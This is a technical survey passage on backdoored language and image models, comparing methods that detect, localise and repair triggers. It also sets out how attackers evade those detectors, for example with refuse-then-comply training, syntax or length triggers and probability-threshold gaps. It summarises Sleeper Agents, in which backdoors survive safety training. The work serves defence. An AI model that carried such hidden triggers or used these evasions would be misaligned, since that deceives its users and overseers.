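Generating the ten samples as a batch took 0.67 seconds, compared with 2.78 seconds one after another, because all ten share the same input. The whole test took about 0.9 seconds per request. A variant that samples only the first word cut this to about 0.4 seconds, and its AUROC was only slightly lower.

The model has to read the request twice because each activation depends on all the tokens before it, so putting the harmful question first changes the activations for the whole request. With a ten-token question, BEAT reads about 510 tokens and writes 100, adding 61% to the 1,000 tokens of the original job. It adds only about 5% to 7% to the 14 seconds the answer takes, since the model reads the input in one pass and writes the samples in parallel. Yi and colleagues timed BEAT on short requests, so the delay would be slightly longer for a 500-token request.

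Batching can also save money for a customer who pays by the token. If the provider charges for the input again with each sample, the customer pays for about 5,100 input tokens across the ten samples instead of 510.

### When BEAT fails

An attacker who knows the harmful question can train the model to keep refusing it even when the trigger is present. This attack cut BEAT's AUROC to 0.43. Yi and colleagues consider it unrealistic, because the defender can keep the question secret and change it.

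A more practical evasion is to train the model to begin every triggered answer with a refusal and then comply. This reduced BEAT's AUROC to 0.47, but sampling 50 tokens instead of 10 restored it to 0.96. The longer samples would raise the added work to about 1,010 tokens, roughly doubling the computation for the request.

The attacker can also use sentence structure as the trigger, and appending the request to another question may disrupt that structure. With this trigger, the AUROC fell to 0.94, or 0.97 with three harmful questions. Training the backdoored model to stay close to a clean one lowered the AUROC further, to 0.80, but the backdoor then worked only 15% of the time.

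Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) got much worse results with BEAT in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. On four of five small models, it did no better than chance. On the fifth, it caught 2% of triggered requests at a false positive rate of 5%. This may be because BEAT needs a model that reliably refuses the harmful question, and small models with weak safety training may not. An operator should check that the model reliably refuses the question before relying on the test.

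BEAT would also miss any trigger that leaves the model's refusals intact, which may include triggers that make the model recommend a brand or write insecure code.

### Watching for abnormally confident text

Backdoors with a fixed target, such as a command that downloads and runs a script, are among those BEAT is least suited to. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) detects them from the probabilities the model assigns to its own output. If 10% of 10,000 training examples contain the same target and the model trains on the full set three times, it sees the target 3,000 times but each clean answer three times. It therefore tends to write the whole target with near certainty.

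ConfGuard counts how many tokens in a row have a probability above 0.99. It resets the count to zero at any less certain token and stops the answer when the count reaches eleven. The model has already computed these probabilities, so the check increased the time per answer only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, ConfGuard caught an average of 94% to nearly 100% of triggered requests, depending on the model and dataset. The average false positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.6%. The highest rate was for a Qwen model on commonsense questions, and the team suspects that the model had already been trained on similar questions. ConfGuard can fail to distinguish clean text that a model has memorized from an attacker's target.

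False alarms should also be more common in longer answers. The tests stopped each answer after 50 tokens, and on ordinary chat the false positive rate was about 5%. If every 50-token stretch of a 500-token answer independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of clean answers would set one off. Operators would need to measure the real rate, which may be lower because some prompts are more likely than others to produce confident text.

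The rule also misses short targets. The neuron edit by Zeng and colleagues can plant a seven-token command, which is too short to bring the count to eleven unless the surrounding text is equally predictable. The rule may also miss insecure code and slanted product reviews, which have no fixed wording.

### Comparing the answer with a second model

A second model that the same attacker has not tampered with can catch targets with varied wording. *CleanGen*, by Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), uses such a reference model to check every token x of the answer by computing

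s = P(x) / P_ref(x),

where P is the probability from the main model and P_ref the probability from the reference. If s is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and uses the reference model's choice instead. It repairs the answer as the model writes it and never has to label the request as triggered.

CleanGen reduced the success rate of each of the five attacks tested to 3% or less. Two of the attacks had subtle targets, an unfair opinion and a preference for a particular brand. On clean requests, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens, with almost no effect on answer quality.

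However, this threshold can miss some backdoors. A probability cannot exceed 1, so s cannot exceed 20 if the reference model gives a token a probability above 5%. Suppose either of two functions would be plausible in a program, but one is insecure, and the reference model would generate the insecure one 10% of the time. A backdoored model could generate it every time without CleanGen replacing any tokens.

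To save time, the main model writes four tokens at a time, and the reference model checks each group in one pass. If the reference model is as large as the main one, this adds about a quarter to the writing time, plus the time to rewrite any discarded tokens. The measured increase ranged from 19% to 50% and averaged 30%. For the 500-token answer, the reference model reads about 1,000 tokens, including the prompt, and replacing 5% of the tokens can add as many as 80 more.

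Wang and colleagues compared CleanGen with ConfGuard and measured a much larger slowdown for CleanGen, at 2.42 times the normal latency. They used CleanGen as a detector by comparing its answer with the model's ordinary answer, so the figure probably includes the time to generate both. In this setup, CleanGen flagged 54% of clean requests on the commonsense questions but 2% in ordinary chat. The team suspects that the two models' training differed too much for a fair comparison on the commonsense questions.

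Finding a suitable reference model can be difficult, because it must use the same tokeniser as the main model and be free of the same attacker's backdoor. If the main model is much more capable, its better answers may also contain tokens to which the reference model assigns a low probability, and CleanGen would replace them.

### Other uses of a second pass

A second model can also check a prompt before the suspect model answers it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains the second model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary text. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* explains that, after training, the difference between the two models' activations is close to zero on harmless prompts but rises sharply on prompts that trigger the backdoor. On all eight backdoored models in the study, the method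 ranked trigger prompts above harmless ones much more often than chance would.

The gap also widens for prompts that resemble the trigger. This helps someone scanning a model for an unknown backdoor, who can start with a wide range of topics and narrow them down. In live traffic, however, it would cause false alarms. If a backdoor responds to a phrase about Harry Potter, harmless questions about the books might also score highly.

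A model can also serve as its own reference. *STAR*, by Park, Park and colleagues (2026), compares the probability of each output token with and without the prompt:

sₜ = log P(rₜ | x, r₁…rₜ₋₁) − log P(rₜ | r₁…rₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt and rₜ is the t-th token of the answer. It keeps a running total, gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k), and flags the answer if the total exceeds a threshold. The constant k keeps small, ordinary differences from accumulating. The second term takes one extra pass over the finished answer, and the team reports a delay of less than half a second.

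STAR had an AUROC close to 1 in most tests, but in these tests the attacker planted misleading reasoning in the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. STAR may do worse on a backdoor in the weights. If the model can complete the target output from its first token, as BAIT assumes, the later tokens would be likely even without the prompt, and STAR's running total would barely rise.

### The cost of one request

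The table compares the tests for the same request, which normally uses 1,000 tokens and takes about 14 seconds. Added tokens include those that a second model reads. The delays for ConfGuard and CleanGen are calculated from their measured percentages and the 14-second answer time. The delay for the activation-matched model assumes that reading the prompt takes about as long as STAR's extra pass.

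| Test | Added tokens | Added delay | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | Almost none | Before the answer |
| Activation-matched model | 500 | Under 0.5 s | Before the answer |
| BEAT | About 610 | 0.7–0.9 s | Before the answer |
| ConfGuard | 0 | 0.05 s | At the eleventh confident token |
| CleanGen | 1,000–1,080 | 2.6–7.0 s | During the answer |
| STAR | 500 | Under 0.5 s | After the answer |

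A second model also takes up memory even when no requests arrive. In Wang and colleagues' tests, CleanGen needed about 7 gigabytes of extra memory, while ConfGuard needed none. A service can shorten the delay by running BEAT or the activation-matched model alongside the main model and holding back the answer until the test finishes. This does not reduce the computation.

### Long conversations and hidden weights

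An attacker can spread a trigger over several messages, each harmless by itself, so a test of only the latest message would miss it. CleanGen avoids this problem by checking the answer, and it cut the success rate of a backdoor planted in multi-turn conversations from 65% to 2%. A linear probe could also work in principle, because the activations at the last token depend on the whole conversation, but Mahmoud and colleagues tested their detectors only on simpler requests.

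To check a message in a conversation, BEAT would have to append the whole conversation to its harmful question. After ten exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, it would process over 10,000 tokens to check the next message. The service could avoid most of this processing by storing the model's earlier computation on the combined text, but it would then need a second cache for every open conversation.

A customer who cannot see the model's weights cannot use linear probes or activation matching, which need internal activations. ConfGuard needs the probability of each output token, which some providers reveal, and CleanGen also needs to replace tokens as the model writes. BEAT needs only text, so it works with any service that lets the customer sample several answers, but it does not protect against backdoors that do not affect refusals.

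## Locating the trigger in a flagged input

A screening test usually flags a whole request without showing which part activates the backdoor. Localisation is the search for that part, so that the defender knows what to repair and can dismiss false alarms.

The defender has a flagged prompt, which probably contains the trigger, and the output it produced. Someone scanning a downloaded model has neither and may have to search quadrillions of possible strings. A flagged prompt of 16 tokens, by contrast, has only 136 contiguous spans.

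### Halving an image prompt

T2IShield's binary search assumes that a fragment containing the trigger will still produce the attacker's image. It compares images using CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as vectors:

1. Split the prompt in the middle and generate an image from the first half.
2. If its similarity to the original image exceeds 0.85, keep the first half.
3. Otherwise, generate an image from the second half, and keep that half if the similarity exceeds 0.85.
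4. If neither half passes, treat the prompt as a false alarm and stop.
5. Repeat with the half that passed until one token remains.

In the following example, the trigger is token 11 of a 16-token prompt.

| Round | First half | Second half | Images generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tokens 1–8: different | Tokens 9–16: similar | 2 |
| 2 | Tokens 9–12: similar | Not tested | 1 |
| 3 | Tokens 9–10: different | Tokens 11–12: similar | 2 |
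| 4 | Token 11: similar | Not tested | 1 |

The search takes four rounds and six images here. Depending on the trigger's position, it takes four to eight images, or 200 to 400 denoising steps. Removing the tokens one at a time would take 16 images, or 800 steps. A clean prompt often needs only two images, because the search stops as soon as neither half resembles the original.

Wang and colleagues tested the search on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean prompts. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 86.4%. CLIP gave better results than DINOv2, another image encoder, at all five similarity thresholds they tried.

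That score comes from a balanced test, but in the earlier example of a service with 10,000 requests, screening flagged 90 triggered prompts and 495 clean ones. If the search had a precision and recall of 86% on a balanced set, it would report a trigger in about 78 of the triggered prompts and 67 of the clean ones. Precision would rise from 15% to 54%, but almost half of the reported triggers would be ordinary words. An operator should therefore confirm a trigger before changing the model.

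### Triggers that the search misses

The search can also clear a prompt that contains a trigger. Suppose a backdoor needs both tokens of "mignneko", which Stable Diffusion tokenizes as "mign" and "neko". If the first split falls between them, neither half produces the target and the search stops. Even if they stay together until the last round, that round separates them, because Wang and colleagues set the final length to one token.

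Stopping at two tokens would solve only part of the problem, because a two-token trigger can start at 15 positions in a 16-token prompt, and a split would cut it in two at seven of them. Removing tokens one at a time avoids this because losing either token disables the trigger.

The search also fails when the target changes only part of the image. One BadT2I backdoor uses an invisible character as its trigger and adds a patch to the image. If the prompt is "A dog is laying next to a couch" with the invisible character in front, the first half of the prompt still produces the patch. But that half doesn't mention the couch, so the new image may differ too much from the original to pass. The second half produces no patch, so the search may label the prompt clean.

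Zhai and colleagues found signs of this difference inside the models. With Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, masking an ordinary word in a triggered prompt hardly changed the network's activations, because the trigger determined the whole image. With BadT2I and EvilEdit, ordinary words still affected the activations. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is safe, and the service should keep blocking the prompt until it passes another test.

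### Reusing the screening results

NaviT2I already scores each word by how much the activations change when the word is masked, so the highest-scoring word is the obvious candidate for the trigger. When Zhai and colleagues averaged a simpler version of this measure over 500 prompts for each of four attacks, masking the trigger changed the activations more than masking an ordinary word did. However, they evaluated the final scores only for detecting triggered prompts, so it is unclear how often the highest-scoring word is the trigger.

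An operator could check the suspect word by removing it and generating one more image, which takes 50 denoising steps. If the target disappears, the operator could then place the word in a few unrelated prompts to see whether it produces the target there too. If the trigger is a phrase such as "beautiful cat", NaviT2I may give the highest score to only one of its words, so the operator should also test the suspect word together with its neighbours.

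TNC-Detect finds the denoising steps at which the noise prediction jumps. *Backdoor Sentinel* uses the pattern of these jumps to choose which steps to repair. The repair covers the first 20% of the steps for two versions of BadT2I, and the first 60% for EvilEdit and a personalisation attack. The defender can then retrain the model on those steps using the whole flagged prompt, without knowing which words form the trigger.

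This is especially useful against EvilEdit, because a repair that erased the trigger phrase "beautiful dog" might damage the model's ability to draw dogs. But TNC-Detect examines only the first 60% of the steps, and for EvilEdit and the personalisation attack, the repair covers all the steps it examined. Only the BadT2I results narrow the location further.

### Removing words from a language prompt

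With a language model, a defender can delete or mask part of the prompt and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. One forward pass gives the probability of every token in that answer, so the model does not have to generate a new one. For a 500-token prompt, testing each token separately takes 500 passes, while testing spans of ten tokens takes 50.

Searching for the trigger by repeatedly halving the prompt would take at most 18 passes, but it can fail on a backdoor that switches off refusals. Such a backdoor is visible only when the prompt contains both the trigger and a harmful request, and halving may separate them.

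ONION, an older defence for text classifiers, deletes words that make a sentence less natural. It works better against odd trigger words than against ordinary trigger sentences. In *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (2023), a standard attack with word triggers succeeded on 14% of inputs after ONION filtered them, but an attack with a trigger sentence succeeded on 99%.

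### Using gradients to score every word at once

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Patcher*, locate the trigger from a single harmful answer that a user has reported. Let x be the prompt and r the answer. They compute

L = −Σₜ log P(rₜ | x, r₁…rₜ₋₁)

and give each prompt token i the score Sᵢ = ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖, where eᵢ is the token's embedding. A high score means that a small change to the token would strongly affect the probability of the harmful answer. A clustering algorithm then divides the scores into a high and a low group, and the tokens in the high group become the suspected trigger. This takes one forward and one backward pass, or at most about as much computation as three forward passes, however many tokens the prompt contains.

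Across five attacks and four datasets on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method found 90% to 98% of the trigger's tokens, and 81% to 91% of the tokens it picked belonged to the trigger. But every attack used the phrase "Current year: 2026", and one added two nonsense words, so the results may not hold for very different triggers. Poisoned samples also made up half of the fine-tuning data.

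Gao and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than asking other language models to pick out the suspicious words. It also beat methods that trace an answer to the passages that influenced it. Those methods often selected relevant but harmless text. In *Unmasking Backdoors*, Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2026) also linked triggers to gradients in classifiers, finding that the trigger dominated both the gradients and the attention.

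The clustering always produces a high-scoring group, even for a prompt without a trigger, so it cannot reveal a false alarm by itself. A defender can delete the suspected tokens and run the request again to see whether the model refuses. If a prompt contains two independent triggers, the first search may find only the stronger one. Gao and colleagues therefore repair the model and then search the prompt again. They warn that their method may not work if the attacker edits the weights directly.

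### Finding the attention heads involved

Once the defender knows the trigger, they can look for the parts of the model that respond to it. Each attention layer contains several heads, which weight the earlier tokens in different ways. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, test the heads one by one. They first average each head's activation over 96 triggered prompts. They then insert that average into the model while it processes a clean prompt x, and compute

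I(h) = P(y | x, aₕ = āₕ)^(1/m) − P(y | x)^(1/m),

where y is the backdoor's output, m is its length in tokens, aₕ is the activation of head h and āₕ is the average. A head scores highly if its triggered activation makes the backdoor's output more likely even though the prompt is clean.

A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has 1,024 heads, so testing each one on 1,000 clean prompts takes about a million forward passes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a faster approach, attribution patching, which first estimates each component's effect and then runs the exact test only on the most promising components. If the estimates use gradients, one forward and one backward pass per prompt can rank all the heads. Testing only the top 50 exactly would reduce the total to the equivalent of about 53,000 forward passes.

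To check the result, Yu and colleagues switched off the highest-scoring heads and measured the attack success rate:

| Model | Effect of the backdoor | No heads off | 1 head off | 16 heads off | 32 heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Wrong news category | 100% | 98% | 29% | 10% |
| Llama 2 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 100% | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 2 | Obeys harmful requests | 76% | 61% | 8% | 4% |
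| Qwen 2.5 | Wrong news category | 92% | 90% | 60% | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Obeys harmful requests | 79% | 75% | 67% | 54% |

Switching off 32 heads, about 3% of the total, cut the success rate by more than 90% in only two of the six cases. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a LessWrong post that repeats the experiment, reports that the fixed-refusal results are even weaker. On Llama 2, the measured success rate fell to 65%, but many of the other answers were refusals in slightly different words. If these are counted, the backdoor still worked about 99% of the time. Switching off heads also made both models refuse some ordinary requests.

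*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found a greater effect from single heads. Making one head in a critical layer spread its attention evenly reduced attack success by 38% to 60%. These figures are not directly comparable because the study used other backdoors and did not remove the head's output.

The heads involved may also contribute to the model's normal behavior. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines models with 1 to 24 billion parameters in which a trigger changes the output language. The trigger heads overlapped with the heads that normally control the language, with a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one) of 0.18 to 0.43. If the two groups are the same size, they share about 31% to 60% of their heads. Removing the trigger heads could therefore damage the model's normal choice of language.

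An attention head can also matter without storing the backdoor. *Weight Patching* (2026) warns that a component with important activations may only pass on a signal from the weights responsible for the behaviour. A search limited to attention heads also cannot find the neurons that Zeng and colleagues rewrote, because those are in a feed-forward block.

### Triggers without a location

Some triggers, such as the sentence structure in IBA, are a property of the whole input. Deleting almost any word may break the structure, which could make several harmless words look suspicious. Word filters also work poorly on such triggers. After filtering with ONION, the attacks in *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* still succeeded on 63% of inputs with a style trigger and 62% with a syntax trigger.

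In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input. When the trigger was instead the string "cf", a gradient-based method clearly identified it. With the length trigger, the method's high scores were spread over the words around and after the point where the input became long enough to activate the backdoor.

A defender who suspects such a trigger can rewrite the flagged prompt several times, each time keeping its meaning but changing only its word order, style or length. If the target disappears when only the word order changes, the trigger is probably the sentence structure. Testing five rewrites of an image prompt takes five generations, about as many as the binary search. The defender can then use the original prompt and its rewrites as examples for the repair instead of guessing at a trigger word.

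Examining the model's internals may also help. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes a method for finding attention heads whose patterns become unusually similar on triggered inputs. The method requires no prior knowledge of the trigger's form, so a defender can use it even when the trigger isn't a specific word.

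## Repairing the model and testing the repair

After confirming a backdoor, a defender can block the requests that trigger it, replace the model or repair it.

Blocking triggered requests takes effect at once and leaves the model unchanged. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a detector for prompts that cause unusual activation spikes inside a LoRA adapter. On a DeepSeek model with three kinds of backdoor, it cut the attack success rate from at least 86% to below 5%, with no effect on clean prompts. But the operator must screen every request for as long as the model is in use, and any triggered request the detector misses still reaches a working backdoor. Blocking also rejects innocent requests that contain the trigger, which matters if the trigger is an ordinary phrase such as "beautiful dog".

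Replacing the model is the safest choice if a clean copy exists. If an attacker edited the weights in a company's storage, the company can download the original again. If the backdoor is in an adapter, the user can remove the adapter. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, removed the adapter from every poisoned model they tested, and all the backdoors stopped working. But this also removes the abilities the adapter added. *Backdoor Sentinel* gives the same reason for repairing image generators instead of replacing them, since a replacement lacks the abilities that a service added with its own fine-tuning. Full retraining could restore them, but only with clean data and far more computing.

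A repair is meant to keep those abilities. It may fail unnoticed, so an operator should keep blocking flagged requests until the repaired model passes its tests.

### Erasing a known trigger from an image generator

ReFACT and UCE were designed to change what an image generator associates with a word, such as an artist's name. A defender can also use them to erase a trigger by giving it the same meaning as an empty prompt, so that the rest of the prompt determines the image. UCE takes about five seconds and ReFACT about a minute.

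ReFACT edits one layer of the text encoder. The layer works like a lookup table, in which a word's internal pattern k retrieves a value v, the information the encoder associates with that word. ReFACT searches for a value v* that makes the encoder's output for the trigger match its output for the replacement text. It then replaces the layer's weights W with new weights W′ so that W′k = v* for the trigger's pattern k, while changing the values for other words as little as possible.

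UCE edits the matrices that bring the prompt into the cross-attention layers. For each matrix W, it finds the new matrix W′ that minimises

‖W′c − Wc₀‖² + Σⱼ ‖W′pⱼ − Wpⱼ‖²,

where c is the embedding of the trigger, c₀ that of the empty prompt, and each pⱼ that of a word the defender wants to preserve. The first term makes the trigger act like an empty prompt, and the second keeps the other words as they were. A formula gives the answer directly, so UCE needs no training.

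In T2IShield, Wang and colleagues tested ReFACT and UCE on 16 triggers, using 100 prompts containing each trigger. ReFACT cut the average attack success rate from 0.97 to 0.01. UCE cut it to 0.20, completely disabling ten of the triggers but having no effect on "coffee", "kitty" and "mignneko".

UCE also spoiled the images. Wang and colleagues used CLIP to compare the models' images with normal ones and found an average similarity of 0.52 before the repair, 0.85 after ReFACT and 0.53 after UCE. With the Rickrolling triggers, UCE stopped the attacker's image every time, so the success rate alone would have made the repairs look perfect, but the new images were barely more similar to normal ones than the attacker's had been. The team suggests that a meaningless trigger, such as a foreign letter, is easier to represent in the text encoder, which ReFACT edits, than in cross-attention.

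### Repairing an image generator from one flagged prompt

Both edits depend on localisation having found the right words. TNC-Detox, the repair method in *Backdoor Sentinel*, needs only a flagged prompt and the denoising steps at which the backdoor acts:

1. Ask a language model for 100 longer versions of the prompt that keep the original text and add a scene, an object or a style. Whatever the trigger is, it stays in the prompt.
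2. Generate an image for each version with the backdoored model, and another with a reference model that draws the flagged prompt normally.
3. Add noise to both images, as at one of the affected denoising steps.
4. Fine-tune the backdoored model on those steps alone, using the loss below.

L = ‖ε̂(x_ref) − ε‖² + λ cos(ε̂(x_ref), ε̂(x_bad))

Here x_ref and x_bad are the noisy versions of the reference image and the attacker's image, ε̂ is the model's noise prediction given the triggered prompt, and ε is the noise added to the reference image. The first term teaches the model to produce a normal picture from the triggered prompt. The second term, with a weight λ of 0.1, pushes the predictions for x_ref and x_bad apart to disrupt the model's generation of the attacker's image. Training with the first term alone left an average attack success rate of 0.392.

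*Backdoor Sentinel* compares TNC-Detox with ReFACT and UCE on attacks that are harder to repair than those in the T2IShield tests. The table gives attack success rates and, in the last column, the average Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much a model's images for clean prompts differ from those of a clean model. Lower is better.

| Repair | BadT2I, one token | BadT2I, several tokens | EvilEdit | Personalisation | Average success | Image distance |
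|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.468 | 0.929 | 0.849 | 42.9 |
| ReFACT | 0.005 | 0.745 | 0.373 | 0.817 | 0.485 | 43.0 |
| UCE | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.914 | 0.232 | 90.2 |
| TNC-Detox | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 42.4 |

ReFACT still worked on a one-token trigger but mostly failed on longer ones, which explains much of the gap between its 0.485 here and its 0.01 in the T2IShield tests. UCE stopped EvilEdit but made the model much worse on clean prompts, where its image distance rose from 36 to 112. EvilEdit had already overwritten the model's concept of a "beautiful dog", and UCE then erased the replacement without restoring the original. TNC-Detox avoids this problem because the reference images show the model what a dog should look like.

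The comparison favours TNC-Detox in one respect, because the reference model was Stable Diffusion 1.4, the clean original of the backdoored models in the table. The image distance measures closeness to a clean model, not whether a service's own fine-tuning survives. On the personalisation attack, the repair moved the model closer to a clean one, reducing the distance from 55 to 35. Some legitimate personalisation might disappear in the same way, so a service should test its own subjects and styles separately.

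TNC-Detox trains for 50 steps on two examples at a time, which takes about three minutes on one A100. Training on all denoising steps needed about 200 training steps to reach a similar attack success rate, and it damaged clean images more. The three minutes may not include generating the 200 images. That would take about 11 minutes at 3.2 seconds per image, the time for a 50-step image on an RTX 4090 in the study that introduced DAA. A defender could save time by using fewer images, since the repair also brought the success rate to zero with only ten versions of the prompt, although image quality was somewhat worse.

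### Fine-tuning a language model on clean data

The simplest repair for a language model is to fine-tune it on clean examples in the hope of removing the backdoor. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study led by Anthropic, made many researchers doubt that this works. The team planted backdoors in language models and then applied the usual safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to behave that way. The backdoors survived, most persistently in the largest models. Adversarial training stopped the bad behaviour on the testers' prompts but not on prompts with the real trigger, so it mainly taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely.

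Later results on clean fine-tuning are mixed. The command-line agents that Hu and colleagues trained kept their backdoors through clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fu and Gao cite work by Luong and Chen in which clean fine-tuning failed to remove backdoors from LoRA adapters because it changed the weights too weakly. But clean fine-tuning was the most effective repair in the *LoRAScan* comparison. The table lists how often the DeepSeek model showed each backdoor behaviour, first with the trigger and then without it.

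| Repair | Obeys harmful requests | Negative sentiment | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% / 25% | 100% / 1% | 100% / 2% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 10% / 8% | 2% / 0% | 9% / 10% |
| CROW | 86% / 24% | 100% / 1% | 100% / 2% |
| Wanda pruning | 87% / 48% | 86% / 11% | 70% / 6% |
| Lower-precision weights | 85% / 27% | 100% / 1% | 100% / 2% |

After clean fine-tuning, the model refused 9% of requests both with and without the trigger, so the trigger no longer made any difference. As a side effect, the model refused about five times as many ordinary requests as before. Without the comparison to clean requests, the 9% refusal rate on triggered requests might look like a remnant of the backdoor.

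Fine-tuning on a small dataset takes little computing. For an 8-billion-parameter model, one pass over 100 examples of 500 tokens each needs about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, as much as answering 150 of the 1,000-token requests used to compare the screening tests. It is hard to know how much data is enough, since *Sleeper Agents* used far more training than this and failed to remove the backdoor.

### Training a model to resist an unknown trigger

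CROW and BEEAR try to make fine-tuning more reliable by simulating the effect of a trigger. Neither needs to know what the trigger is.

CROW starts from the observation that a model's internal state usually changes gradually from layer to layer, whereas a trigger causes abrupt changes. It alters the embeddings of clean prompts slightly, in the direction that makes these changes larger, and then fine-tunes the model to minimise

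L = L_task + α Σₗ (1 − cos(hₗ, hₗ₋₁)),

where L_task is the ordinary training loss, hₗ is the internal state after layer l, and α sets the weight of the consistency term. Each training step takes about twice as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning, because finding the alteration needs its own forward and backward pass. About 100 clean examples are enough to run it.

CROW greatly reduced attack success in its developers' tests, but in the *LoRAScan* comparison, success rates for all three backdoors were identical before and after training, to two decimal places. This suggests the training barely altered the model, perhaps because the settings were too weak. The result is therefore better evidence that CROW needs careful tuning than that its idea is wrong.

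BEEAR instead uses the fact that a trigger shifts a model's internal state in roughly the same direction across different prompts. It alternates between finding a single vector that makes the model misbehave when added to its internal state on many prompts and adjusting the weights so that the model behaves well even with that vector added. In its developers' 2024 tests, BEEAR cut attack success from over 95% to below 1% for backdoors planted during safety training, and from 47% to zero for backdoors that produced malicious code. The defender has to supply examples of the behaviour to look for, so BEEAR is well suited to a backdoor that switches off refusals but could miss one with an unexpected purpose, such as promoting a brand.

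*Backdoor Collapse* describes another approach, a two-stage method called Locphylax that uses known backdoors to remove unknown ones. The defender first adds backdoors with triggers they choose, which draws the unknown backdoor towards them inside the model, and then trains the model to answer those known triggers normally. A repair that depends on this link between the backdoors could miss one that works through a different part of the model.

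### Pruning and merging

Pruning removes weights or neurons that seem to serve the backdoor. General-purpose pruning does this poorly. After pruning with Wanda, a method for making models smaller, attacks on the DeepSeek model still succeeded at least 70% of the time. The share of harmful requests the model complied with when no trigger was present also rose from 25% to 48%, so Wanda damaged the safety training more than the backdoor.

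Pruning works better when the backdoor sits in a few identifiable components. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) trained adapters in which only a few components are active at a time. Removing the components responsible for a backdoor stopped it on at least 99.9% of new prompts in every test model, and models with adapters spanning several layers followed instructions as well as before. In ordinary adapters, the components to remove often made up more than half of the adapter. An attacker has no reason to publish a backdoor in a sparse adapter, so this result is more useful to a team that trains its own adapters than to one that downloads them.

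Merging averages the weights of the suspect model with those of other models fine-tuned from the same base. It needs no training data, and averaging two 8-billion-parameter models takes about as many operations as generating one token. If only one of the two contains the backdoor, an equal average halves the weight changes that produce it, but also halves those that produce the skills the user wanted, unless the other model has the same skills. The defender therefore needs a clean model trained for a similar purpose, and a defender who has one may not need the suspect model.

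### Editing an adapter in seconds

*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), a news report on the Russian site SecurityLab, describes three new repair methods. The first edits an adapter's weights, which cut attack success from nearly 100% to below 10% without retraining. The second works during fine-tuning on data that may be poisoned. It steers the backdoor into a separate block of the model, which the team switches off before release. In most tests, this reduced attack success to between 0% and 10%. The third trains copies of the suspect model to respond to different triggers, suppresses the components that all of these backdoors use, and then fine-tunes briefly on ordinary tasks to restore quality.

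The paper behind the adapter edit is by Li and Kim, and Fu and Gao reran their method alongside a simpler one. Fu and Gao's attacker trained adapters on 1,000 clean examples and 50 poisoned ones. When a request contained a comment reading "cf_debug_mode", the model answered with a command that downloads and runs a script. The repair works separately on each of the adapter's 168 weight changes BA:

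1. Run 12 ordinary instructions through the model, with and without each of six added phrases.
2. Record how each phrase changes the adapter's output, and find the direction u along which these changes vary most.
3. Replace B with B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B, so that the adapter can no longer push the model in that direction.

The repair took under five seconds on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Across 1,000 new triggered requests, attack success fell from 70.3% to zero. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, because adding harmless phrases such as ", thank you" revealed nearly the same direction as the trigger did. The adapter's strongest direction dominates its response to almost any added phrase, and the backdoor in these adapters used that direction. The repair failed on Spark-X2.6-4B, where attack success fell only from 17.5% to 16.2%. Fu and Gao attribute this failure to a backdoor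 spread over all of the adapter's directions.

The edit may also remove much of what made the adapter useful. After the repair, the model's perplexity on clean answers, which measures how badly it predicts them, was 23.3, only slightly better than the 24.6 measured with the adapter switched off. Retraining the adapter on clean data took 69 seconds for 100 examples and about nine minutes for 1,000, so for a small model the five-second edit is mainly useful to someone who has no clean data.

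*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also changes an adapter's directions layer by layer, using the trusted base model for comparison. Huo and colleagues built each patch within 20 seconds and report that the method worked against five attacks on three models. In Fu and Gao's rerun, attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time after patching.

### Steering the model away from the backdoor

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations whenever the model runs, without changing its weights. The new activations are h′ = h + αv, where v is the direction and α is the strength. This takes only a few thousand operations per token, which is negligible, but finding the right direction is hard.

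Linear probes seemed a promising basis for repair, since Anthropic's probe detected triggered prompts so well. In November 2026, *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tested this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers built a direction from Anthropic's six published questions and steered the models along it. This worked no better than steering them in random directions. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A probe can therefore find a signal that accompanies the backdoor without finding the mechanism that causes it.

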